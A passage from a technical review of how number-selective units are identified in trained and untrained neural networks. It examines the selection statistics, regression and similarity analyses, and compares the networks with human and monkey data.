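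A fifth of the images were empty and identical in all three sets, so they could not contribute to a set effect. They also made the number test easier to pass, because a unit that only distinguishes some dots from none has a number effect. A fifth of the selected units preferred zero.

The sets also differ little for a single dot. One dot in the standard set had a radius of 18 pixels, and so an area of about 1,020 pixels, while one dot in the equal-area set had an area of 1,200 pixels. The total areas differ substantially only when there are two or more dots.

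Nasr and Nieder repeated the count with numbers from 0 to 30 and found 9.3%, so the narrow range is probably not the main reason for the high share. The noise and the empty image could still explain it. Their result shows that the rule again selects about a tenth of the units under somewhat similar conditions. It does not answer Zhang and Wu's objection, because Nasr and Nieder did not report how the share changes as the number of images grows.

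### How averaging creates a peak

Nasr and colleagues also used the same responses to determine each unit's preferred number and to draw the pooled tuning curves, which produces a peak even if the units have no tuning.

A unit whose response does not depend on number still gets a preferred number. Its average for each of the sixteen numbers comes from 21 images, so the averages scatter a little around a single true value, and the number that happens to have the highest average becomes the preferred one. For sixteen independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the other fifteen lie on average 0.12 below it. If an experimenter averages a thousand such units that all "prefer" eight, the chance variations cancel at every number except eight, where each unit was chosen for being high. The pooled curve is flat with a spike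 at eight. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, as Nasr and colleagues did with theirs, makes the spike reach the top of the graph however small it was.

The remedy is to divide the images in half, using one half to select the units and find their preferred numbers, and the other to draw the curves. Chance differences in the first half do not recur in the second, so the curve for the imaginary units becomes flat. A unit with real tuning keeps its peak, although the peak is usually somewhat lower. The selection has to use only the first half because the analysis of variance also tends to select units whose averages are spread out by chance. Seven images per cell are awkward to divide, but an experimenter working with networks can generate more.

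Pure noise cannot fully explain the published curves. The curves of Nasr and colleagues decline gradually over neighbouring numbers and widen as the preferred number grows. There is no reason to expect either feature from independent noise, which would give isolated spikes.

Noise on top of a smooth response is harder to rule out. Suppose that many units respond more and more strongly up to about twenty items and then level off. Noise would then determine which of the six tested numbers from twenty to thirty produces a unit's highest average. Grouping these units by preferred number would give six pooled curves, each rising gradually to a peak at a different number. The layer would appear to contain detectors for twenty, twenty-two and so on, even though all the units have the same underlying curve. Only 321 of the 3,601 units preferred a number in this range, and their counts increase from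 21 at twenty-four to 133 at thirty, roughly as expected if responses rise with number and noise sometimes shifts their peak. The curves for one, two and four items are less vulnerable to this problem because they are based on far more units and on larger relative differences in number.

Zhang and Wu drew pooled curves for untrained networks with two different kinds of random weights, and these too resembled the curves of monkey neurons. They attribute the resemblance to the small sample. Circular selection may have contributed, but smooth responses in the random network could also be responsible, and pooled curves from a single batch of images cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because random weights can produce this resemblance, it is poor evidence that object recognition gives rise to animal-like number detectors. Zhang and Wu noticed an exception to their negative conclusion.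 In the object-trained network, units that preferred one, two or four had curves similar to those in their number-trained network, which they thought deserved further research.

### What the share of selected units measures

Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), applied the rule on a larger scale. They suspected that Zhang and Wu had found nothing with large samples because a network trained on photographs was tested on dots. They therefore trained and tested their networks on rendered images of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts. One kind of network learned to name the objects, a second to classify images by number, and a third to do both. With 16,000 test images, 0.39% of final-layer units passed in the object network, 0.05% in the number network and 0.19% in the network that learned both.

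All three shares are below the 1% expected from pure noise. With so many images, the test has an even chance of detecting a set effect that is only about 0.05% of the residual variance, so a very low share was nearly certain in advance. One set also contained ten objects absent from the other two. To pass, a unit's response had to be almost unaffected by the kind of object shown. Brandes and colleagues conclude that single units do not have specialised representations of number, but their test could not have found units that represent number well and respond slightly to something else.

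Among Brandes and colleagues' networks, the object network had the most selected units, but it classified number poorly from any of its layers. The number network had the fewest, yet it scored 0.64 on new images of familiar objects, and the combined network scored 0.69, on a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, for sixteen possible answers. So the share of units that pass does not track how well a network can distinguish numbers. Brandes and colleagues also cite *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024), which reports that number could be read more accurately from an object-trained network when the selected units were left out.

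Cho and colleagues reach a similar position with a different test. The selection rule hardly distinguished their trained and untrained networks, but a harder task did. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to choose which of two arrays had the higher proportion of white dots. When that array contained fewer white dots than the other, the classifier was right 60.6% of the time with the trained network and 49.9% with the untrained one, no better than guessing.

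### Better criteria

A reviewer of Zhang and Wu's paper had already raised this point. In the reports that NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, published on *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, the reviewer objects that a larger proportion of selective units need not mean a better sense of number, and asks how selective the units are. The reviewer suggests eta squared, the share of a unit's total variation that an effect accounts for:

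η² = sum of squares for the effect / total sum of squares

Unlike a p value, eta squared does not shrink towards zero just because the experimenter adds images, but it is too high in small samples. In the original design, a unit that responded only to noise would on average have an eta squared of 4.5% for number (15 of 335 degrees of freedom) and 9% for the interaction. Omega squared, a corrected version, removes most of this bias. An experimenter could require, for example, that number account for at least 20% of a unit's variation, and that the set effect and the interaction together account for no more than a tenth as much as number does. These limits are a matter of judgment, but they are explicit, whereas the limits implied by a significance test change with the number of images.

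The reviewer also notes that Zhang and Wu did not correct for the number of tests, and estimates that about 1% of the selected units are false positives. That estimate is too low, because the 1% applies to all the units that have no number effect, not to the selected units. Up to 376 of the 3,601 selected units, or about a tenth, could be false positives. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests and would require a p value below about 0.0000003 for the number effect. Applying the same correction to the set effect and the interaction would be a mistake, because a stricter threshold would make these effects harder to detect, so more units would be selected.

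An equivalence test avoids this asymmetry. The experimenter first decides how large a set effect would be too small to matter, and a unit passes only if the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is a difference of 0.1 residual standard deviations between the average responses in any two sets. With seven images per cell, the 90% confidence interval for such a difference extends about 0.22 standard deviations to either side, so no unit could pass. With 200 images per cell, it extends only 0.04, and a unit with no real difference between two sets would pass that comparison about 98% of the time. Adding images therefore makes it easier to tell units that are close to invariant from units that are not. A unit can have equal averages over all numbers without being invariant, as the unit that followed area showed, so the experimenter also has to limit how much the sets may differ at each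 number. That requires even more images, but testing a network on them takes little effort.

The experimenter can also use new images to check preferred numbers directly. After selecting units with one batch, they can count how many have the same or a neighbouring preferred number in a second batch made under the same rules. A unit whose preferred number is eight in the first batch and twenty-six in the second is not a detector for eight, even if its number effect is significant both times.

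## Measuring how much number, size and spacing each contribute to a response

An analysis of variance answers yes or no for each unit, and the answer can change with the number of images. A regression estimates how strongly a unit's response depends on each magnitude, and more images only make the estimates more precise. The experimenter draws images along DeWind and colleagues' axes of number, Size and Spacing and fits one equation to each unit's responses:

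r = b₀ + b₁ log₂ n + b₂ log₂ Size + b₃ log₂ Spacing + error

Here r is the response and n is the number of dots. Because the logarithms have base 2, each coefficient is the change in response when the corresponding magnitude doubles and the other two stay the same.

### Three invented units

Suppose an experimenter shows three units the same four images. All four have the same Spacing, so only the coefficients for number and Size affect how each unit's response differs between images. Total area follows from the earlier equation A = √(Size × n).

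| Image | Total area | Number unit | Total-area unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dots, Size 40,000 | 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 dots, Size 40,000 | 800 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 dots, Size 160,000 | 800 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 16 dots, Size 160,000 | 1,600 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| **Number coefficient** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Size coefficient** | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When the number of dots doubles twice, from 4 to 16, the mixed unit's response rises by 2, or 1 per doubling. When Size quadruples, the response rises by 0.4, or 0.2 per doubling.

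The total-area unit has a positive coefficient for number even though it responds only to area. To identify a number unit, the other two coefficients must therefore also be close to zero. Each rival magnitude has its own pattern of coefficients. A unit that follows the logarithm of total area has equal coefficients for number and Size. For total perimeter, with equal circles, the number coefficient is three times the Size coefficient. For density, the number and Spacing coefficients are equal and opposite.

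The three coefficients also define an arrow in a space with one axis for each. The smaller the angle between this arrow and the direction of a magnitude, the more closely the unit follows that magnitude. Total area lies 45° from number, and total perimeter only 18.4°. The mixed unit's arrow is 11.3° from number and 7.1° from total perimeter, so the unit follows total perimeter more closely than number. If Spacing has no effect, this is true of any unit whose Size coefficient exceeds about a sixth of its number coefficient.

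The model in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* shows two of these patterns. It passes dot images through filters of six sizes that respond to local contrast, then adds up their outputs. The sum rose equally with number and Size and hardly changed with Spacing, as expected of a measure of total area. Park and Huber then divided each filter's output by a weighted sum of the outputs around it. This one step changed the coefficients to 13.68 for number, 1.54 for Size and 0.78 for Spacing. The Size coefficient was about a ninth of the number coefficient, so the summed response was closer to a measure of number than to one of total perimeter.

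### Classifying units by explained variation

A straight-line fit works for a monotonic unit but can miss a unit tuned to a particular number. If a unit's average responses to 4, 8 and 16 dots are 1, 3 and 1, the fitted line has a slope of zero when number is on a logarithmic scale. The experimenter can instead fit a separate average for each number and calculate R², the share of variation explained, which in this case equals eta squared. Repeating the calculation for the levels of Size and Spacing gives each unit three values, one for each property.

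DeWind, in *The number sense is an emergent property* (2019), applied this measure to AlexNet. He counted a unit as number-selective if R² was above 0.1 for number and below 0.001 for both Size and Spacing, and found some that qualified.

In *The “Fraction Sense” Emerges from a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Chuang, Hubbard and Austerweil (2020) applied the same rule to VGG16, another network trained to recognise objects. They used 125 images, one for each combination of five numbers (1 to 5), five Sizes and five Spacings. To estimate how many units would pass by chance, they shuffled the images' number labels 3,000 times and recounted each time. In the first convolutional layer, 0.056% of units passed, which chance could explain (p = 0.334). In the last convolutional layer, 1.53% passed, well above chance (p = 0.0003).

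The limit of 0.1 is lenient, because nine tenths of a selected unit's variation can still come from other sources, such as the positions of the dots. The number of dots may therefore be hard to infer from the unit's response to a single image.

The limit of 0.001 may be too strict, because even a unit that ignores Size will have some R² for Size by chance. With 125 images in five levels, this R² averages about 0.03 for a unit that responds only to random variation, which is thirty times the limit. Reducing the average to 0.001 would take about 4,000 images. Unless Chuang and colleagues corrected for this, their rule rejected many units that ignore Size and Spacing. Adding images would let more of these units pass, whereas adding images in Zhang and Wu's tests reduced the share of selected units.

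DeWind also reports that AlexNet's discrimination of numbers closely follows the functions that describe human and animal choices, and that its activation patterns place the numbers in the right order. He attributes this to some combination of the network's architecture and its training on objects, and suggests that the number sense of animals might likewise have "come for free" with the evolution of object vision. The ordering is weak evidence that the network encodes number itself, because a network that followed total area would tend to produce the same order. The choices a network makes when comparing numbers are more informative if the experimenter also uses them to estimate the influence of Size and Spacing.

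### Comparing networks with people

Testolin and colleagues made these estimates for people and networks. Forty students saw two arrays of dots side by side for a quarter of a second and judged which had more dots. They were right on 83% of trials.

The networks were deep belief networks, which learn from images without labels. Each had two stacked layers of hidden units, and each layer learned to reproduce its input from the activity of its hidden units. Testolin and colleagues trained 144 of these networks on 65,912 dot images, using twelve combinations of layer sizes with twelve random starting points each. They then trained a linear classifier to compare two images using the network's activations, without changing the network.

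For both people and networks, the regression predicted the probability of choosing the array on the right:

p(right) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ R_number + b₂ log₂ R_Size + b₃ log₂ R_Spacing)

Each R is the ratio of the right array's value to the left array's. Φ converts the sum into a probability, so a sum of zero gives 50%. The full equation also allows for 1% of responses being random guesses.

For example, an observer with no preference for either side might have coefficients of 3 for number, 0.5 for Size and 0 for Spacing. With 12 dots on the right, 10 on the left and equal Sizes, the sum is 3 × 0.263 = 0.79, and the observer chooses correctly 79% of the time. If the left array has twice the Size of the right, the sum drops to 0.29 and the observer chooses correctly 61% of the time.

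Number had the greatest weight in people's choices, but Size, Spacing or both had a detectable influence on 35 of the 40 participants. In the group as a whole, Spacing had a clear effect and Size did not (p = 0.18).

The table gives the angles between the fitted arrows and the directions of number and total perimeter. The last two columns give approximate weights calculated from these angles. These weights don't account for differences between individuals, whose biases can point in different directions.

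| Observer | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter | Weight of Size relative to number | Weight of Spacing relative to number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10.79° | 18.39° | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Networks after one pass through the images | 15.61° | 11.69° | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.49° | 15.96° | 0.05 | 0.06 |

After one training pass, the networks' choices followed total perimeter more closely than number. After 200 passes, they followed number more closely than perimeter, and also more closely than the adults' choices did. The classifier received the same training at both stages, so the improvement must come from changes in the hidden units. Testolin and colleagues compare this with earlier data from children, in which the weight of number rose markedly from age four to adulthood while the weights of Size and Spacing fell moderately. The resemblance is incomplete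 because number was already the main influence on the four-year-olds' choices.

The early result does not show that the networks were measuring perimeter, because the same coefficients can be described in several ways. For example, the mixed unit has coefficients of 1 for number and 0.2 for Size. For equal circles, replacing Size with another magnitude changes the number coefficient but not the predictions.

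| Second predictor | Number coefficient | Coefficient of second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total area | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Item area | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Total perimeter | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The unit can therefore be described as responding to number with a slight bias towards large dots, or as responding mainly to perimeter and partly to number. More images of equal circles cannot distinguish these descriptions, because any two of number, Size and total perimeter determine the third. For the same reason, a regression that includes all three cannot estimate a separate coefficient for each.

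The ambiguity applies only to mixed responses. A unit that responds only to number has a coefficient of zero for the second predictor in every version of the equation, and a unit that responds only to total area has a number coefficient of zero once the equation includes total area. The finding that the networks moved closer to number with training is therefore more certain than any claim about which other magnitude they used at first.

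Testolin and colleagues favour the view that networks process several magnitudes at once, without constructing number from the others. Their coefficients are compatible with this view but do not show how the network arrives at its choices, because they only describe how those choices depend on the image.

### Representational similarity analysis

The comparison task also does not show how much of the result depends on the classifier, which learned from labels marking the image with more dots. Representational similarity analysis examines the network's activations without training a classifier. It measures how much the activation patterns for two displays differ and tests which property of the displays predicts those differences.

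The experimenter first records the activation of every unit in a layer for each type of display. For each pair of displays, the distance between the two activation patterns is usually one minus their correlation across units. These distances form a dissimilarity matrix. The experimenter then builds a candidate matrix for each property, such as number or total area, containing the difference in that property between the same pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how well each candidate matrix predicts the activation distances, controlling for the others.

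In an invented example, display P has 4 dots with a total area of 400, Q has 16 dots with a total area of 400, and R has 4 dots with a total area of 1,600. Differences in number and area are measured in doublings.

| Pair | Difference in number | Difference in total area | Distance between activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| P and R | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Q and R | 2 | 2 | 0.70 |

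Each doubling of number adds 0.30 to the distance, and each doubling of total area adds 0.05, so the layer as a whole distinguishes these displays mainly by number.

Testolin and colleagues used 27 types of display, combining three levels each of number, Size and Spacing, and averaged the activations over ten images of each type. Their matrix therefore contained 351 pairs of display types. When they entered the three axes together, the coefficient for number was far larger than the other two at both stages of training.

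They also correlated each candidate matrix with the network's matrix without accounting for the others. After one pass through the training images, the rank correlation was 0.51 for number, 0.52 for total perimeter and 0.69 for the convex hull. After 200 passes, it was 0.33 for number, 0.33 for perimeter and 0.30 for the hull. These correlations cannot distinguish number from perimeter, because the two candidate matrices are so similar.

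The correlation for number fell with training from 0.51 to 0.33, and number reached joint first place only because the correlations for convex hull and perimeter fell further. Its coefficient in the regression on the three axes also fell. Testolin and colleagues nevertheless take these results to support the idea that training sharpens the encoding of number. Performance on the comparison task can improve despite these declines, because a trained classifier can ignore variation irrelevant to number, while a distance between whole patterns includes all of it. The evidence for sharpening therefore comes mainly from the comparison task.

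In *Distinct neural representational geometries of numerosity in early visual and association regions* (2025), Karami, Castaldi and colleagues recorded brain activity in 31 adults judging the number of dots. They built candidate matrices for number, item area, total surface area, field area and density. They then used semipartial correlation, which removes from one candidate matrix whatever the other four can predict and correlates the remainder with the matrix built from the brain recordings. Number made its own contribution in almost every visual region tested, but field area made a larger one in several regions. A unique contribution from number therefore does not mean that number is the main influence.

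The method is still limited by the mathematical dependence among the properties of a dot display. Item area, field area and number together determine total area and density, so an ordinary regression on logarithms could not include all five. The matrices of Karami and colleagues can include them because they contain absolute differences, and the absolute difference in total area is not always the sum of the absolute differences in number and item area. The estimated contribution of number therefore depends partly on the assumption that neural distance increases linearly with each absolute difference.

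### Single units and populations

Representational similarity analysis describes a whole layer, which can encode number even if no single unit does. Suppose one unit follows the logarithm of total area and another follows the logarithm of item area. Subtracting the second response from the first gives the logarithm of number. The first unit has coefficients of 0.5 for number and 0.5 for Size, and the second has −0.5 for number and 0.5 for Size, so both would fail any test for a number unit.

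Recent work on generative networks gives this possibility some substance. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and then reconstruct the image from it. Rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off between the amount of information in such a code and the error in the reconstruction. Training minimised

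reconstruction error + β × |information in the code − C|,

where C is the capacity that the researchers set and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from it. They varied C from 50 to 5,000 nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The training images showed 1 to 50 squares and had no number labels. By their estimate, describing the position and size of every square in the fullest images takes at least 511 nats.

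D'Amato and colleagues then fitted a linear regression that predicted the number of squares from the code. At the highest capacity, its average error on new images was 1.71 squares, and errors grew with number. In a separate test of whether an image contained more or fewer than 25 squares, precision was close to that of human adults. Lower capacity reduced precision and led to underestimates of large numbers. Since the squares varied in size, adding up pixels would have confused a few large squares with many small ones. The encoder must therefore have partly separated number from size, even though it learned only to reproduce images.

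The regression predicts number from a weighted sum of all the values in the code, so it can succeed even if no single value follows number by itself. Many redundant monotonic units could support it equally well. For example, the responses of a hundred units could all rise by 1 with each doubling of number. With each doubling of Size, half of the responses could also rise by 0.3 and the other half fall by 0.3. Each unit would clearly be affected by Size, but their average would depend only on number. Removing one unit would change the average's Size coefficient from 0 to only 0.003 or −0.003.

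A selection test would find no number units in this population, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network did not encode number. This may partly explain why the number-trained network of Brandes and colleagues classified number well with almost no selected units. Testolin and colleagues likewise describe number in their networks as a population code, carried jointly by the hidden units. Training can also redistribute such a code. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* reports that number training changed both the preferred numbers of single units and the patterns across whole layers.

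Finding a few units whose coefficients are almost entirely for number does not show that the network's information about number is concentrated in them. They may be the extreme cases in a population with a wide range of coefficients. Showing that the network encodes number requires a test of the whole layer, which does not replace evidence about a particular unit when the claim is about that unit.

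### Response shapes and missing predictors

The regression assumes that responses are linear in each logarithm and that the effects add up. A unit that sums white pixels breaks the first assumption, because its response is proportional to total area rather than to the logarithm of total area. It would respond to the four images of the first example with 400, 800, 800 and 1,600, so going from 4 dots to 16 adds 400 at the smaller Size and 800 at the larger one. The regression correctly gives number and Size equal coefficients, as expected for total area, but the fit is imperfect. Taking the logarithm of the response would solve this problem for this unit, but the logarithm is undefined when a response is zero, as many rectified responses are for some images.

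Tuned responses can break the second assumption. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity to number from specificity to it and cites a brain-imaging experiment in which preferred number depended on item size. A unit might respond most to eight dots when they are small but to four when they are large, even if its average response is the same for both sizes. The regression would then show no separate effect of Size, although Size determines the unit's preferred number. Testing for an interaction between number and Size would reveal this dependence.

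Researchers can also fit a separate response model for each candidate magnitude and compare how well the models predict responses. Harvey and Dumoulin (2017) did this for an area of the human parietal lobe in *Can responses to basic non-numerical visual features explain neural numerosity responses?* They showed the same sequence of numbers in several types of display with very different visual features. A model based on number predicted the brain responses more accurately than models based on simple non-numerical features. This method avoids fitting a straight line to a tuned response, but it can rank only the models that the researchers included.

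A regression on number, size and spacing leaves out the arrangement of the dots and unevenness in their size, and both can affect a response. In Park and Huber's normalised model, irregular spacing lowered the summed response by 5.98% compared with regular spacing, and grouping the dots lowered it by 2.99%. Mixing dots of very different sizes, with total area and number unchanged, lowered it by 5.87%.

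An omitted property that varies independently of number adds scatter but does not bias the number coefficient. The results can be misleading if the omitted property rises with number and hardly changes with Size or Spacing. Suppose it rises by 0.9 with each doubling of number. A unit that responds only to this property, with a coefficient of 1, will then have a number coefficient of 0.9 and coefficients near zero for Size and Spacing, so the regression will classify it as an almost pure number unit. Aggregate Fourier power, the contrast of an image summed over orientations and spatial frequencies, is one candidate for such a property.

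## Number-selective units in networks that were never trained

A network trained to recognise objects may contain number-selective units for reasons unrelated to its training. The natural comparison is the same network before training, which has the same layers and connections but random weights. If the untrained network also contains number-selective units, they must come from its architecture, its random weights, the test images or the selection rule. Only differences between the trained and untrained networks can be effects of learning.

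An untrained network still has small input patches, shared weights, rectifiers and pooling layers, which engineers chose because they work well on images. Finding number-selective units in such a network shows that these units can arise without learning, but they may still depend on a suitable architecture.

Random weights also differ from one draw to the next, so a single untrained network is a poor baseline. Nasr and Nieder averaged their untrained results over 100 draws. Cho and colleagues compared 20 trained networks with 20 untrained ones and matched their starting weights, so that an unusual draw would affect both sides of the comparison.

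### The randomised AlexNet

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Kim, Jang and colleagues showed dot images to an AlexNet with random weights. They followed the design of Nasr and colleagues, with 1 to 30 items and three image sets that controlled for dot size, total area and convex hull. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, 8.52% of the 43,264 units, or about 3,700, passed the selection rule. About 430 would pass the number test by chance.

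In an earlier version of the work, from the abstracts of the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), the researchers made their untrained network by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling destroys learned patterns such as edge filters, but shuffling within a layer preserves the layer's average weight and share of negative weights, which training may have altered. Drawing new random weights avoids this problem. Zhang and Wu, Nasr and Nieder, and Cho and colleagues each drew weights from a different distribution, and between 7.7% and 16.91% of their units were number-selective. The selectivity therefore doesn't depend on traces of training or on one way of drawing the weights.

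Kim and colleagues also tested whether the selected units' responses could be used to decide which of two images had more dots. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), a summary from the researchers' university, this worked even when total area or dot size was incongruent with number. The summary concludes that the units encode abstract number independently of other visual cues.

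The test rules out only the cues that the experimenters reversed, so it does not support such a broad conclusion. Also, only the network is untrained. In tests of this kind, a linear classifier learns from labelled examples how to weight the units' responses. The classifier's success shows that the responses contain information related to number, but the network makes no comparison by itself.

Cho and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with white dots on black and found almost no benefit from training. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained AlexNet and 85.4% with the one trained on over a million photographs. They then tried eight combinations of dot colour and background, including multicoloured dots. Accuracy with the untrained network stayed between 79.5% and 84.7%, and the trained network's advantage ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

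### How random weights turn a rising signal into a peak

Kim and colleagues traced the tuned units to units in earlier layers whose responses only rise or only fall with number.

A random filter can easily produce a signal that rises with the number of dots. Suppose it gives no response to a plain background, and its rectified responses around one dot add up to 5. If the dots are identical and well separated, the responses to n dots add up to 5n. A signal that falls with the number of dots needs a filter that responds to the background. Cho and colleagues, for example, used a standard preprocessing step that subtracts the average brightness of photographs, so black pixels enter the network as negative numbers. A filter with mostly negative weights then responds strongly to an empty black image, and each white dot reduces that response.

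A simple unit shows how a later layer can turn such signals into a preferred number. Let s be the base-2 logarithm of the number of items. Two earlier units respond to s above different thresholds, one with max(0, s − 1) and the other with max(0, s − 2). The later unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2:

r = max(0, max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2))

| Items | s | max(0, s − 1) | max(0, s − 2) | Response r |
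|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The unit is silent at two and eight items and peaks at four, although both of its inputs only rise with the number of items. Between two and four items, only the first input is active, so the unit's response rises. As the number increases beyond four, the second input subtracts twice as much as the first adds, so the response falls.

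One rising and one falling input can produce exactly the same curve:

r = max(0, 1 − max(0, 2 − s) − max(0, s − 2))

Here the falling input suppresses the unit below four items, and the rising input suppresses it above four. With positive weights, they would produce a dip at four, so the peak depends on the negative weights.

Random weights often produce such combinations. Suppose the two weights in the first formula are independent draws from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The unit peaks at four items if the first weight is positive, the second is negative and the second is larger in magnitude. Each condition has a probability of one half, so one unit in eight has a peak. In half of the units, the response only rises with the number of items, provided the range of numbers is wide enough. The remaining three eighths never respond.

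These fractions suggest why monotonic responses should outnumber peaked ones, but they do not predict how many tuned units a network will contain, because actual units have far more than two inputs. If a unit's inputs all have similar curves, almost any weighted sum of them has that shape or its mirror image, and peaks at one end of the range. A peak in the middle requires inputs with different shapes and weights that make their contributions oppose each other.

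The same construction reproduces the broadening of tuning curves that accompanies Weber's law. Raising both thresholds by one gives a unit that peaks at eight items and is silent at four and sixteen. Its curve is twice as wide as the original when measured in items, but equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The broadening comes entirely from the logarithm in s. If s were proportional to number, units with equally spaced thresholds would have equally wide curves. KAIST Breakthroughs lists agreement with Weber's law as a feature that Kim and colleagues' units share with animal neurons, but any compressed signal passed through random weights could produce this feature.

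### What the rising signal could be

In this construction, s could be the logarithm of any image statistic that rises with number, instead of number itself. The unit would then be tuned to a value of that statistic.

A unit tuned to total area is the easiest to detect, because its response would stop changing with number in the equal-area set, and the interaction test should reveal this.

Tuning to total perimeter is harder to detect. In the images of Nasr and colleagues, eight dots have a total perimeter of about 350 pixels in both the standard set and the equal-area set, so a unit tuned to that perimeter would prefer eight dots in both. An experimenter who checked only whether the preferred number stayed the same would mistake it for a unit tuned to number. Its tuning curve would be wider in the equal-area set, however. Perimeter is proportional to number in the standard set, so half or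 double the perimeter corresponds to four or sixteen dots. In the equal-area set, perimeter grows only with the square root of number, so the same changes correspond to two or thirty-two dots. An interaction test could catch this difference in width, but only if variation between images with the same number of dots did not hide it.

Tuning based on a statistic that rises with number in the same way in all three sets would pass every part of the selection rule. Finding tuned units therefore does not show which statistic, if any, supplies the rising signal in these networks, and that has to be tested separately.

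### What training changes

In Nasr and Nieder's test with zero to four dots, 16.91% of units were selected in the untrained network and 10.47% in the trained one. The higher share doesn't mean that the untrained network has a better number code. If preferences were spread evenly, each of the five numbers would be preferred by 20% of the selected units. Zero was preferred by 20% in the trained network but 32.6% in the untrained one, where preferences were crowded towards both ends of the range, as they would be if many of the units were monotonic.

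Nasr and Nieder point out that real neurons represent the middle of the range more evenly than network units do. The difference is smaller in the earliest monkey data, where about three fifths of the number-selective neurons also preferred one end of the range. Crowding at an end of the range therefore does not reliably show that a network differs from a brain.

The untrained units' responses also varied much more, with an average standard error of more than a third of the tuning curve's full height. Some of this difference may come from the artificial noise that Nasr and Nieder added to the network. The noise barely affected how the trained network classified photographs, but an untrained network may not tolerate it. Nasr and Nieder conclude that untrained networks represent number, but that the representation is "more pronounced and mature" after training on objects.

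Cho and colleagues looked for an effect of training across the whole layer. Using images of white and black dots, they measured how the layer's activation pattern changed with the total number of dots and with the proportion that were white. They summarised each effect by one or two main directions in the space of all activations, then calculated the smallest angle between the two sets of directions. An angle of 0° would mean that number and proportion changed the pattern in the same way, and 90° would mean that their effects were independent. They also measured how much the responses to different combinations of number and proportion overlapped, from 0 for fully separate to 1 for identical.

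Training on photographs increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all twelve architectures tested. Networks trained on photographs without labels also separated the two quantities better than untrained networks did. Training on artificial images with varied geometric patterns separated the quantities even more than label-free training on photographs did.

Training can also make the separation worse. When Cho and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs but with shuffled labels, the angle was smaller than in the untrained network and the overlap was larger. Experiments on what useful learning contributes therefore need this comparison as well as the untrained network, because comparing with an untrained network alone can show the effect of training but not whether that effect depends on correct labels.

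One of their results is also relevant to tests with incongruent cues. They trained a network on images of pure noise and then used a classifier to pick the array with the higher proportion of white dots.

| Trials | Network trained on noise | Network trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher proportion, fewer white dots (incongruent) | 72.5% | 60.6% |
| Higher proportion, more white dots (congruent) | 52.3% | 78.9% |
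| All trials | 56.4% | 75.2% |

The network trained on noise looks better on incongruent trials alone. Cho and colleagues do not know why, but a tendency to choose the array with fewer white dots would produce this pattern, since that choice is right on every incongruent trial and wrong on every congruent one. A classifier could take a similar shortcut in the number task by choosing the array with smaller dots, which would be right whenever total area is equal. Accuracy on incongruent trials is informative only alongside accuracy on congruent trials.

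### Units for proportion and difference

Members of the same research group applied the method to other quantities. In *Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks*, Choi, Lee and Paik (2022) showed an untrained AlexNet images of white and black dots. Some units responded selectively to a particular proportion of white to black dots, and a separate group responded to a particular difference between the two counts. Choi and colleagues report that these preferences did not depend on the total number of dots or their total area. The full paper, *Comparison of visual quantities in untrained neural networks* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023), presents the result as a model of how newborn animals could compare quantities before they have any visual experience.

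Choi and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They took the rising responses to white or black dots that they had observed in the preceding layer and connected them with random weights. This produced both proportion-selective and difference-selective units. In a theoretical model, the curvature of the rising responses determined which kind a unit became.

Three images show why curvature matters. Suppose one input rises with the number of white dots, W, another rises with the number of black dots, B, and a later unit subtracts the second input from the first.

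| White dots | Black dots | W − B | log₂ W − log₂ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.32 |

If the inputs are proportional to the counts, the unit responds equally to the first and third images because the difference between their white and black dot counts is the same. If the inputs are proportional to the logarithms of the counts, it responds equally to the first and second because both have twice as many white dots as black. Two thresholds and a negative weight then turn either response into a peak, as before.

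The doubt about the rising signal also applies here. If all the dots in an image are the same size, the proportion of dots that are white equals the proportion of the dot area that is white, even when the experimenter changes the total number or the total area. A unit that responded to the average brightness of the dots would then look like a proportion unit. Telling the two apart requires images in which the white and black dots differ in size.

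Random networks also contain units selective for much more complex images. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found units that respond selectively to faces.

### Innate number sense or an easy test

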